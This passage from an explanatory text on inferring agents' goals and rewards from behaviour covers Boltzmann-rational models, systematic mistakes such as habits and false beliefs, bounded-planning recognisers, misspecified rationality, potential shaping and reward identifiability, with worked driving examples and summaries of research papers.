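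Comparing models is usually more informative than any single correlation. The movement cue's correlation of 0.96 in the first maze experiment would look like strong evidence for it if it had not also been tested on the animations with the unused gap.

Even a perfect match would not show how people arrive at their answers. They might apply a general theory of how rational agents behave, or imagine themselves in the agent's place and ask what they would do. Baker and colleagues note that their 2009 models are compatible with both. They propose recording how observers plan in a setting, then testing whether those plans, including any errors, predict how the same observers interpret someone else's behavior.

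## What if the agent's mistakes are systematic?

A Boltzmann policy describes an agent whose mistakes are random. The agent makes each choice independently, and a mistake is less likely the more reward it would lose. But many real mistakes follow a pattern. People keep to a familiar road after a faster one opens, act on outdated information, or take the nearest reward without looking further. An observer who treats such behaviour as random error can become more confident in the wrong reward function with every observation.

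Suppose a driver works at the hospital and turns north at the junction every morning out of habit, although going east would save a minute. The observer knows that the driver has the same destination each day, but not which one. With β = 1, the observer gives a turn north a probability of 0.98 if the driver is going to the airport and 0.27 if the driver is going to the hospital. With equal priors, the odds in favour of the airport are 3.7 to 1 after one morning and about 650 to 1 after five, a posterior of 99.8%. If the driver's mistakes were random, they would go east on most mornings, and the observer would soon settle on the hospital.

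Lowering β only delays the error. At β = 0.1, the odds in favour of the airport are 3 to 1 after five mornings, but they pass 1,000 to 1 after thirty.

### False beliefs and short horizons

A false belief can mislead the observer in the same way. Suppose the driver has heard, wrongly, that roadworks add 12 minutes to the eastern road. Going north then seems best to the driver for all three destinations, so the turn is almost no evidence about where the driver is going. An observer who doesn't know about the rumour still gives the airport a probability of 78%.

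The observer can treat the driver's belief as another unknown. If there is a 20% chance that the driver has heard the rumour, then after one turn north the observer assigns 61% to the airport, 26% to the hospital and 13% to the station. After five mornings of turning north, the airport's probability rises only to 70%, because a driver who believes the rumour would go north every time, whatever the destination. Even a small prior probability of a systematic cause therefore limits how sure the observer can become.

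Ramírez and Geffner's 2011 method, which they illustrated with the search through drawers, bases its Q-values on the agent's beliefs, so the observer has to know what the agent believed at the start and how reliable its senses are. With Baker and colleagues' food-truck model, the observer considers many possible initial beliefs and can recognise a mistaken one, but the inference is harder.

Sometimes the observer is mistaken instead. If the eastern road really is closed and only the driver knows, the driver makes no error, but the observer still draws the wrong conclusion. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies this problem, where a robot is wrong about which options a person had. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot thinks were available, as judged by the true reward function, so the robot's estimate moves strongly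 towards the opposite reward.

Short-sighted planning can mislead the observer just as badly. Suppose each step costs 1 and the task ends when the agent takes a prize. A prize worth 5 is three steps away, and a prize worth 20 is eight steps away in the other direction. Taking the larger prize earns 12 overall, and taking the smaller earns 2. An agent that looks only four steps ahead never considers the larger prize, so it takes the smaller one. Its Q-difference under its true reward function is then 2 − 12 = −10. A candidate reward function that gives the distant prize no value makes taking the nearer one optimal, so the Q-difference under that candidate is 2 − 2 = 0. With β = 1, the observer therefore favours the wrong candidate by e¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1.

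*Human irrationality* (2021) gives a similar example and also measures the harm in randomly generated decision problems and a driving environment. It compares an observer who knows what kind of irrationality the agent has with one who always assumes a Boltzmann policy with β = 10. The wrong assumption did much more harm than the irrationality itself. Some kinds of irrationality even made the reward easier to infer if the observer knew about them.

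### Learning habits from demonstrations

An observer with records of an agent's past behaviour can use them instead of working out how the agent should pursue each goal. Elhadad and colleagues give the example of a person who leaves home for either a grocery shop to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. Two routes to the shop take equally long, but the person always takes the one through a park to the north. When this person walks east, a recogniser that assumes only optimal behaviour can't tell which destination they're heading for. An observer who knew they always go to the shop through the park would guess the workplace.

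Their system, GRAIL, trains one policy for each candidate goal on demonstrations of an agent pursuing that goal. They tried three training methods. Behavioural cloning learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. The other two methods are adversarial. A second network is trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's, while the policy is trained to make them hard to distinguish. One of these methods also learns a reward function. GRAIL needs no planner to infer a new agent's goal. It compares each observed action with the action that each policy would take, and chooses the goal with the smallest average squared difference.

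To test habits, Elhadad and colleagues put goals in the two right-hand corners of a small grid and started the agent halfway up the left side. The agent always took a shortest route, but it went north first on the way to the upper goal and east first on the way to the lower one. Given the first 20% to 40% of each route, all three versions of GRAIL had perfect F-scores. GRAQL, the recogniser based on Q-learning, scored between 0.3 and 0.5.

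The habit explains only part of GRAQL's low score. A route that starts east fits both goals equally well, but a route that starts north leads away from the lower goal. Accurate Q-values would therefore have identified the goal for half of the routes, and guessing on the rest would have raised accuracy to about 75%. GRAQL's learners had mostly practised on routes that started east, so their Q-values for the northern squares were probably poor. The task was also easy for GRAIL, because the agent's first move revealed its goal and the habit had no exceptions.

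Other tests used agents that wasted effort. On the grid, the agent made needless turns before each action but still followed the same path. The table shows average F-scores when the recogniser saw 30% of the trajectory. The adversarial column gives the scores for the version that doesn't learn a reward function.

| Behaviour | Goals | GRAQL | Cloning | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 2 | 100% | 93% | 96% |
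| | 6 | 87% | 79% | 92% |
| Needless turns | 2 | 93% | 100% | 87% |
| | 6 | 57% | 84% | 79% |

Cloning did worse than GRAQL when the agent was optimal and better when it wasn't. This is expected, since Q-values are the right model of an optimal agent and there were only seven demonstrations per goal. The needless turns were regular, so they were more like a habit than noise.

Elhadad and colleagues added random noise to a simulated robot arm's actions and showed the recogniser only 2% of the trajectory. Cloning again did best, with F-scores up to 0.4 higher than those of DRACO, which learns its policies from rewards. Like DRACO, the version of GRAIL that learns a reward function did poorly, so imitation alone doesn't guarantee robustness.

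But GRAIL needs demonstrations for every goal. Cloning used 7 per goal on the grid and 150 per goal for the robot arm. Training takes about 5 seconds per goal on the grid, compared with 300 for GRAQL, but unlike a Q-learner, GRAIL can't train for a goal that nobody has pursued yet. The demonstrations also have to come from agents with the same habits, since one person's fondness for the park is little help in predicting another's route. And if the park closes, a planner can find the new best route from an updated map, while a policy trained on old walks will still predict a route through the park. Elhadad and colleagues didn't test such changes.

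### Agents that plan only a few steps ahead

A model of why agents make mistakes can apply to goals for which no demonstrations exist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model an agent that lacks the computing resources to plan all the way to its goal. It searches for a while, follows the best partial plan it has found, and then searches again.

The agent starts each search with a random limit on how many states it can examine, which averaged 38 in most of the experiments. It uses a version of A*, a standard search algorithm that estimates the total cost f of reaching the goal through each state by adding the cost so far to a rough guess at the remaining cost. Ordinary A* always examines the state with the lowest f next, but this agent chooses a state with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ), where γ sets how random the choice is (it isn't a discount factor here). When the agent reaches its limit,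 it follows the plan to the last state it selected. It searches again when it reaches the end of that plan or when something unexpected happens.

The randomness is therefore in the planning rather than in each action. Once the agent has settled on a bad plan, it may take many wrong steps in a row. A Boltzmann policy would treat each of those steps as an independent error and multiply their small probabilities.

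To infer the goal, a program called Sequential Inverse Plan Search keeps a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan:

1. It draws the initial goals from the prior.
2. After each observation, it extends only those plans that have run out or no longer fit the agent's situation, using the same limited search as the agent.
3. It gives more weight to guesses that predicted what the agent did.
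4. If a few guesses hold most of the weight, it copies the good ones and drops the bad ones.
5. In an optional step, it proposes a goal near the agent's current position, or a new plan that starts near the point where an old one went wrong.

The posterior for each goal is the total weight of the guesses that contain it. The program plans only as far as the observations require, so it never has to solve the whole problem for every goal.

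Zhi-Xuan and colleagues demonstrate the difference in a maze where an agent wants one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one case, the agent ignores two keys it needs and uses its only key on the first door guarding the blue gem, so it can never reach that gem. A person watching would probably still see that the agent wanted the blue gem, and the program infers this too.

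The cost-based score, here the exponential of the simpler cost difference, can't handle this case. No plan now leads to the blue gem, so the cost of reaching it is infinite, and the score rules out the true goal just when the agent has revealed it. After the agent's failure, the cost-based program gave all three gems equal probability. In another case, it chose the one gem that the agent could still reach.

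The score also recovers slowly from mistakes that the agent can undo. In one example, the agent walks a long way before turning back for a second key. By then, the cost-based program strongly favors the yellow gem as the goal, and it continues to do so for several steps after the agent turns back, because the wasted steps still count against the blue gem.

These examples make the cost-based score look worse than it was on average. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested both methods in four domains, on trajectories from agents with limited planning. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when given half of the trajectory, and the average computing time per step.

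| Domain (goals) | Limited planning: correct | Seconds per step | Cost-based: correct | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 50% | 2.3 | 100% | 7.7 |
| Doors, keys and gems (3) | 75% | 0.9 | 70% | 3.1 |
| Block Words (5) | 90% | 4.4 | 100% | 39 |
| Intrusion Detection (20) | 80% | 27 | 100% | 330 |

The agents in this test planned exactly as the limited-planning program assumed, with the same parameters, and the cost-based score still identified more goals in three of the four domains. In the taxi domain, it gave the true goal an average probability of 35%, barely ahead of a tie. Most of the mistakes probably added only a few steps, and an exponential of the cost difference penalizes such mistakes only lightly. Most of the domains don't allow irreversible failure, and the limited-planning program had only ten guesses per goal and didn't use the optional fifth step. The practical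 advantage of limited planning was speed, since the cost-based score took three to twelve times as long per step.

The program's inferences in the gem maze also correlated better with people's average judgements (0.89) than those of an observer using the Boltzmann policy (0.51). These figures come from a pilot study with ten trajectories and only eight participants according to the main text, or five according to the appendix.

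An observer rarely knows how an agent plans, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the program on other agents. Three quarters of the way through plans made by five people, the program identified the right goal in 79% of gem problems and 73% of block problems. It did worst on block-stacking agents guided only by how many parts of the goal were still missing, with 43% correct. Accuracy was even lower, at 37%, when the program correctly assumed they planned this way, so the main difficulty was that these agents behaved almost at random.

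### Mistaken goals and slips

People can also misremember their goal, or make a mistake when carrying out a good plan. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds both kinds of mistake to the limited-planning model. At each step, the agent may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, and it may take a random action instead of the one it planned.

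For example, an agent that wants to spell "pear" by stacking lettered blocks builds "paer" and later corrects it. People recognised the intended word as soon as all four letters were in the tower, and the new model did too. The Boltzmann model favoured "reap", because turning "paer" into "reap" takes fewer moves than turning it into "pear".

The researchers compared the models with the judgements of 18 people in the gem maze and 27 in the block world. The full model's correlations were 0.87 and 0.86, the highest overall in both domains. But the Boltzmann model did slightly better on slips in the gem maze. It also did well on short-sighted plans in the block world, where the agent only had to undo one or two actions and random error is a reasonable description of such a short mistake.

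Participants could discount a mistake without understanding it. When asked about the last trajectories they had watched, they noticed 81% of the mistakes in the gem maze and 70% in the block world, but they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time.

### What happens if β is wrong?

Even if an agent's mistakes are random, the observer can misjudge how common they are. Suppose drivers with β = 0.1 choose each of the three destinations equally often. Of those who turn north, 41% are going to the airport, 33% to the hospital and 26% to the station. An observer who assumes β = 3 expects far fewer mistakes, and would conclude that a driver who turns north has a 95% chance of going to the airport and about a one in three million chance of going to the station.

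The opposite mistake is milder. If the drivers' true β is 3 and the observer assumes 0.1, the observer gives the airport a probability of 41% instead of 95%. The observer is too hesitant, but still ranks the right destination first and can wait for more evidence.

Bajgar and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they tested their inverse reinforcement learning program in grid worlds. Overall, slightly underestimating β did less harm than slightly overestimating it. They used four values of β, ranging from almost random to almost optimal behaviour. For each type of demonstrator, they ran the program with all four values and measured how closely its probability for the best action matched the demonstrator's. With few demonstrations, the program did best when it assumed a β below the true one. With more demonstrations, the value of β explained more of the variation in the results.

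They leave estimating β along with the reward to future work, although other programs already do this. Estimating both is fairly straightforward when the candidates are fixed, because their rewards have a known scale. The observer can then infer β like any other unknown, or adjust it according to how wasteful the behaviour looks, as Masters and Sardina do. In open-ended inverse reinforcement learning, doubling β and halving every reward produces the same Boltzmann policy, so the observer can learn only their product from behaviour. This is a simple case of a wider problem, that an observer cannot separate an agent's rewards from its rationality.

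A single β may also be too simple, because people take more care over some things than others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care how close the cup gets to the laptop or was too busy keeping the cup upright to think about the distance.

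Their model gives each feature of the task, such as distance from the laptop, its own rationality parameter. The probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ measures feature i, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how carefully they attended to it. If βᵢ is zero, every value of θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well. More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't help.

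The robot therefore looks for features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations, names them, and requests new demonstrations that take them into account. It then assumes a high β for the named features in the new demonstrations and a low β for the same features in the old ones. Merker and colleagues tested this approach on a real robot arm with 12 people. The learned reward function improved by 2.1% of the full reward range when the robot named the feature, and got slightly worse when the robot asked for demonstrations without explanation or first showed what it had learned. The gain is small, and the robot always named the right feature in this study, so the result is better evidence that naming the right feature helps than that the robot can identify it.

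Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary β from one judgement to the next. They study people's choices between pairs of answers from a language model, which developers use to train such models. Another language model estimates the probability D that a choice reflects a known bias, and the training program sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

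where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls above it. In most tests, three quarters of the choices favoured the biased answer. The researchers report that this method made the trained model less likely to prefer biased answers.

This could work for those choices, even though lowering β doesn't help with the habitual driver, because a quarter of them were sound and the program gave those more weight than the others. The observer at the junction sees only habitual choices, and lowering β reduces the weight of every morning's choice equally.

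### Agents that are still learning

Some mistakes are systematic but temporary. Someone new to a streaming service may watch several documentaries before discovering that they prefer thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about an agent like this. The agent sees the rewards of its choices, but the observer sees only the choices.

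They first assume only that the learner's average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. In the simplest setting, the observer can predict that the learner's latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss from acting on these predictions is at most one more than the learner's, so the observer eventually does as well as the learner without ever seeing a reward.

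But the observer may never find out how good the other options are. Two viewers might both settle on thrillers and make identical choices, even though one enjoys comedies nearly as much and the other hates them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee that the average error in the inferred rewards shrinks to zero for every such learner.

An agent that keeps making Boltzmann-style mistakes reveals more about its rewards. In the second model, the learner's reward estimates converge to the truth, but it still sometimes chooses inferior options, so the observer can infer reward differences from how often it chooses each one. Suppose thrillers are worth 1 more than comedies and β = 1, so an experienced viewer chooses thrillers 73% of the time. If the viewer splits the first 20 choices evenly and then behaves like an experienced viewer, the observer would estimate a difference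 of about 0.78 after 100 choices and 0.98 after 1,000, because the early exploration becomes a smaller share of the data.

This requires the observer to know β and to fix the total of the rewards, because choices reveal only the differences between rewards. It also requires a long record, but in goal recognition the observer may have only one trajectory, and the agent may still be exploring when that trajectory ends.

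### How far can a small error spread?

No model of an agent is exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model changes the inferred reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse the standard models of behaviour, including the optimal and Boltzmann policies. They find that a very mild error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

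Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so better models of people would reliably lead to better estimates of what people want. They support this with experiments on simulated and human data. However, they also show that small, deliberately chosen biases in behaviour can make the error in the reward arbitrarily large.

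A choice between two actions shows how both results can hold. Under a Boltzmann policy with β = 1, the difference between the two Q-values is the logarithm of the ratio of the actions' probabilities. The difference is 6.9 for an agent that takes the worse action once in a thousand times, and 13.8 for one that takes it once in a million times. These agents behave almost identically, but one inferred difference is twice the other, so when an action is rare, the inference is sensitive to small errors in its probability. If the agent takes each action at least 10% of the time, an error of one percentage point in the probabilities changes the inferred difference by only about 0.1.

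Some errors in the observer's model of the agent do no harm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) summarises earlier work by Skalse and Abate, which found that inference assuming an optimal agent tolerates no error in the model, while inference assuming a Boltzmann policy tolerates a fairly wide range of errors. A wrong β can be harmless. If the observer can choose any reward function and has plenty of data, a wrong β multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number, which doesn't change which plan is best. With a fixed list of candidate reward functions, the same mistake changes the posterior, as it did for the drivers.

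The direction of an error can also matter. The survey describes work by Milli and Dragan in which a learner that wrongly assumes a person is teaching always does worse than one that wrongly assumes the person is only doing the task. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* similarly suggests that designers who can't avoid errors should lean towards the less harmful kinds.

Whether an error in the reward matters also depends on how the reward is used. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy-gradient training, which makes a program's high-reward outputs more probable. An error about an output that the program almost never produces has a negligible effect. Scoring a mediocre output too low can even speed up training, because it steers the program away from that output. But an observer who wants to know an agent's goals has little reason to dismiss such errors, because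 the reward is what the observer is trying to learn.

When there are only a few candidate goals, the observer can calculate how much error the inference can tolerate. Suppose the model's estimate of the log-odds between two goals is off by 0.1 at every step. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and after 50 steps they typically change the odds by a factor of about 2. If they all favour the wrong goal, they shift the log-odds by 5, which changes the odds by a factor of 148. Evidence that should favour the true goal by 100 to 1 would then slightly favour the wrong one.

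## Can behaviour single out one reward function?

Even if the observer's model of the agent is exactly right, including β, and the observer can watch indefinitely, several reward functions can still fit the agent's behaviour equally well. Some differ only in their units, but others lead to different predictions when the roads change.

### Rewards that leave every Q-difference unchanged

Some routes through the driver's town cross a park. One driver only wants to arrive quickly. Another wants this too, but also enjoys entering the park as much as saving five minutes, and dislikes leaving it by the same amount. The pleasure and displeasure cancel on any trip through the park, so both drivers rank all the routes in the same order, and a record of their trips could not show which driver is which.

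More generally, let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the example, γ is 1 and Φ is 5 inside the park and 0 elsewhere. Over a trip through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions to the total reward are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term. If Φ is zero where the trip ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent is already in s₀, so no action can change this amount. The new Q-values and state values are therefore

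Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s).

Subtracting V′(s) from Q′(s,a) gives Q(s,a) − V(s). Every Q-difference and the Boltzmann policy therefore stay the same, so an observer who uses either can't tell the two reward functions apart.

Researchers call this change potential shaping. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) proves that it never changes which policies are optimal. Any other change, except multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, can alter the optimal policy in some environment.

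The observer also can't separate the scale of the rewards from β, because the Boltzmann policy depends only on βQ. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) therefore sets β to 1 and measures rewards in the resulting units.

Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change which behaviour is best if the task never ends, but *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns that it can if the agent controls how long the task lasts. For example, a driver who loses 1 for every minute of travel wants to arrive soon. If 2 were added to the reward for each minute, the driver would gain 1 per minute and do best by never arriving.

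### What an agent's mistakes reveal

The ambiguity is greater if the agent never makes mistakes. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that a large set of reward functions, always including a reward of zero, makes any given policy optimal. They suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by as much as possible. This gives a usable answer, but the observed behaviour is equally consistent with the other reward functions in the set.

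Mistakes provide more information, because their frequency shows how much better one action is than another. If β is 1 and the driver goes north 98.2% of the time, north must be better by 4 minutes. With a reward of zero, the driver would choose each direction equally often, so that reward no longer fits.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a Boltzmann policy determines the reward function except for two kinds of change. One is potential shaping. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average reward, which is possible only when the outcome is random or when the change affects outcomes that never happen. Economists who study sequences of choices met the same problem earlier, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces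 the result on shaping to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) count unknowns to explain the remaining freedom in the reward function. On a grid with 100 squares and four moves, a reward function has 400 numbers, one for each move from each square. The policy provides only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each square add up to 1. That leaves 100 unknowns, the value of Φ at each square.

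They also derive a formula for all the reward functions that fit. It applies to the maximum-entropy model, in which soft values replace ordinary ones. For an observed policy π, the observer can choose any state values v, and exactly one reward function then fits both:

R(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) v(s′),

where P(s′ | s,a) is the probability that action a leads to s′. If v is zero everywhere and β is 1, the reward for an action is just the logarithm of its probability. The driver at the junction then earns −0.02 for going north and −4.02 for going east. According to this reward function, the driver isn't going anywhere in particular and simply likes turning north.

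This odd reward function is still useful for comparing policies in the same environment. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the logarithms correctly measure how much better one policy is than another, because shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount. To single out one reward function, the researchers need an extra assumption, such as a reward of zero for one reference action in each state. That may be sensible for a shopper who can leave without buying anything, but a driver at a junction has no obvious equivalent action.

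### When the roads change

Skalse and Abate show that every reward function that fits a Boltzmann policy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward function in the environment where the observer watched the agent. The ambiguity is therefore harmless in that environment, but these reward functions may rank policies differently from the true one in a new environment.

The driver has to choose between a road on the left with a level crossing and a road on the right that always takes 10 minutes. The table shows the driver's true rewards for the left road and an alternative that fits equally well when the barrier is up 80% of the time.

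| Rewards for the left road | Barrier up | Barrier down | Average if up 80% of the time | Average if up 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −6 | −21 | −9 | −13.5 |
| Alternative | −10 | −5 | −9 | −7.5 |

With β = 1, both rows give a 73% chance that the driver goes left at present. If more trains run and the barrier is up only half the time, that chance falls to 3% under the true rewards and rises to 92% under the alternative.

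Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny change in the environment can cause a complete failure of this kind. For example, suppose the left road is worth 31 when the barrier is up and −169 when it is down. The average is still −9, but if the barrier is up 79% of the time, the average falls to −11 and the right road becomes the better choice. Few people have such strong preferences about barriers, and a prior that favours moderate rewards would make this reward function very improbable. The theorem describes the worst case, in which the observer has no such prior. It also requires rewards that depend on the outcome of an action, not just on the action.

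Potential shaping can also cause trouble when the map changes. The pleasure of entering the park does no harm if the program adds it whenever the driver enters. But if the program attached it to turning north, because the northern road used to lead to the park, its predictions can go wrong once that road leads elsewhere.

The two rewards also stop cancelling if the discount factor changes. If a driver spends ten minutes in the park and γ is 0.9 per minute, entering adds 5 but leaving subtracts only about 1.7, discounted to the time of entry. The park is now worth a detour, although it made no difference when γ was 1.

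An observer can also wrongly attribute to the reward function the effects of something their model leaves out. For example, an observer who doesn't know about the false rumour of roadworks could explain the driver's choices by a dislike of the eastern road. This explanation would fit the driver's choices until the driver learned that the rumour was false.

Economists often want predictions for conditions nobody has observed. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied little, so past behaviour alone couldn't show how people would respond to a much lower one. A team of economists estimated people's preferences and used them to simulate other tax rates. They found that a lower car tax combined with a higher petrol tax could benefit most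 people while raising revenue and cutting emissions. Such a forecast depends on the assumptions used to select one set of preferences from all those that fit the observed behaviour.

### Watching in more than one environment

The observer at the level crossing can remove the ambiguity by watching the driver under both timetables. Let x be the driver's reward for the left road when the barrier is up and y the reward when it is down. If the observer knows that the right road is worth −10, the driver's choices give two equations:

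0.8x + 0.2y = −9 and 0.5x + 0.5y = −13.5.

The only solution is x = −6 and y = −21, the true rewards.

Cao and colleagues prove that if two maximum-entropy agents have the same reward function but different environments or discount factors, their policies usually determine the reward function up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple test of whether two environments differ enough for this. The environments are too similar if shaping with one function in the first and another function in the second can produce the same new reward function.

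Even when two environments pass this test, they may be too similar to be useful in practice. If the barrier is up 80% of the time under one timetable and 50% under the other, an error of 0.1 minutes in the estimated gap between the two averages changes the estimate of x − y by a third of a minute. If the figures are 80% and 79%, the same error changes it by 10 minutes.

A known deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. With one move left, an agent's choice depends only on the immediate reward and whatever it receives at the end. With more moves left, its choice also depends on where each move leads. The observer can separate these two influences by comparing the agent's choices at different times. This fails, for example, if every move takes the agent from a black square to a white one or back. Adding 1 to the reward on black squares and subtracting 1/γ on white ones then has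 no effect on behaviour, whatever the deadline.

Collecting demonstrations in several environments can take a lot of time. A robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight, but a skilled operator has to give every demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let a program choose the environments. It first tries each in turn, then repeatedly picks the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In their experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than others to learn a reward function that transferred equally well. It assumes that β is given, along with the features of the environment that could matter to the agent.

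Asking people to compare short pieces of behaviour can identify the reward even in a single environment. Skalse and colleagues assume that people's answers follow a Boltzmann distribution based on each piece's total reward. Enough comparisons of all possible pieces then determine the reward for every step that can happen. A piece that ends inside the park reveals the pleasure of entering it, because the driver hasn't left yet. Comparing only whole trips from the same starting point wouldn't reveal it.

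### Keeping every reward function that fits

An observer can also keep all the reward functions that fit instead of choosing one. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do this with several imperfect demonstrators. They set a limit on how much reward each demonstrator's behaviour forgoes, and keep only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within its limit.

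If a driver turns north at the junction, a two-minute limit would rule out the station but keep the airport and the hospital as possible destinations. Observing another driver with the same destination but a different starting point might then rule out the hospital.

Extra demonstrators can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that, if the demonstrators cover enough different behaviour, the set can shrink to the reward functions that make the ideal policy optimal, even if none of the demonstrators comes close to that policy. This result requires the limits to be correct. A constant reward always remains in the set, so Kim and colleagues have to add further requirements to exclude such rewards.

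### When the agent's rationality is also unknown

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which can be any rule for turning a reward function into a policy. The planner includes the agent's skills and biases. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

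If we assume nothing about how an agent plans, any reward function can explain any behaviour. A driver who takes the quickest route to the airport may want to go there and plan well, want to avoid it and plan as badly as possible, or want nothing and follow fixed rules that happen to lead there. Watching the driver in other towns doesn't help, because someone with the opposite goal who always chooses the worst route for it will make the same choices on every map. For a single Boltzmann choice, this amounts to reversing the signs of both β and the rewards, which leaves βQ unchanged.

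Preferring the simplest explanation does little to single out one reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Reversing the signs of both takes very little extra code, so simplicity barely distinguishes a reward function from its opposite. An explanation in which the agent wants nothing and just follows a set of rules is also nearly as short as possible, because it needs little more than the policy itself, which every explanation has to be able to produce.

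They also argue that a sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which behaviour is a mistake. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation would treat this as a bias and specify how strong it was and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

This last part of the argument, which they present as a conjecture, is less convincing. An explanation can contain more information than the observations and still be the shortest way to produce them. The law of gravity and a few starting positions are shorter than a table of where the planets were every night, although the law also covers planets that nobody has seen. If people pursue rewards with imperfect planning, a description of their rewards and biases might likewise be the shortest account of what they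 do. But even then, an explanation with the right reward function would be shorter than one with its opposite only by the length of the code for two minus signs, which depends on the programming language.

An observer can narrow the possibilities further by making extra assumptions. For example, assuming that agents usually do better than chance at getting what they want lets the observer dismiss the possibility that the driver is perfectly bad at planning. But it doesn't show whether a hospital worker who turns north every morning does so out of habit or enjoys the northern road enough to give up a minute for it. To choose between these explanations, the observer needs some view of what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. They think people share many of these assumptions, which would explain why people often agree about what others want.

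The observer could also ask the hospital worker what they want. But the answer is another piece of behaviour, and it is evidence about the reward function only if the observer assumes that people's answers tend to match what they want. The result about comparing pieces of behaviour depends on a similar assumption. Such assumptions are often reasonable but not always safe. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's statements about their own values changed with the order of the questions.

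The problem matters more to someone who wants to help than to an observer who only wants to predict the same behaviour again, because all the explanations that fit make the same prediction but can call for different help. *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes predicting people from finding out what would satisfy them. A self-driving car taking the hospital worker to work should go east if the worker turns north only out of habit, but north if the worker enjoys that road.

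### What a short list of candidates adds

In goal recognition, the list of candidates removes most of this ambiguity by assumption. The airport, the hospital and the station all have a reward of −1 per minute, none is a shaped version or the opposite of another, and the observer assumes a Boltzmann policy with a known β. Enough observations can then separate the three. But this doesn't show that the driver is indifferent to the park, because the observer didn't consider any candidate in which the driver cares about it.

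Suppose the observer adds a fourth candidate, a driver who is going to the airport and also has those feelings about the park. Every action has the same probability under both airport candidates, so the odds between them never change. With β = 1 and equal priors for all four, a turn north gives each airport candidate a probability of 44%. The airport's total is then 88%, up from 78% with three candidates, only because the observer listed it twice. The observer can avoid this by dividing the airport's original prior between the two versions.

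Before the agent moves, an observer can check whether any candidate reward functions predict the same behaviour. If two candidates have the same Q-difference for every action in every state, no behaviour in that environment can distinguish them. The observer can then repeat the calculation with a change to the environment, such as a closed road or a new timetable, to see whether the two candidates predict different behaviour there. Comparing several changes shows which one would make the agent's behaviour most informative.
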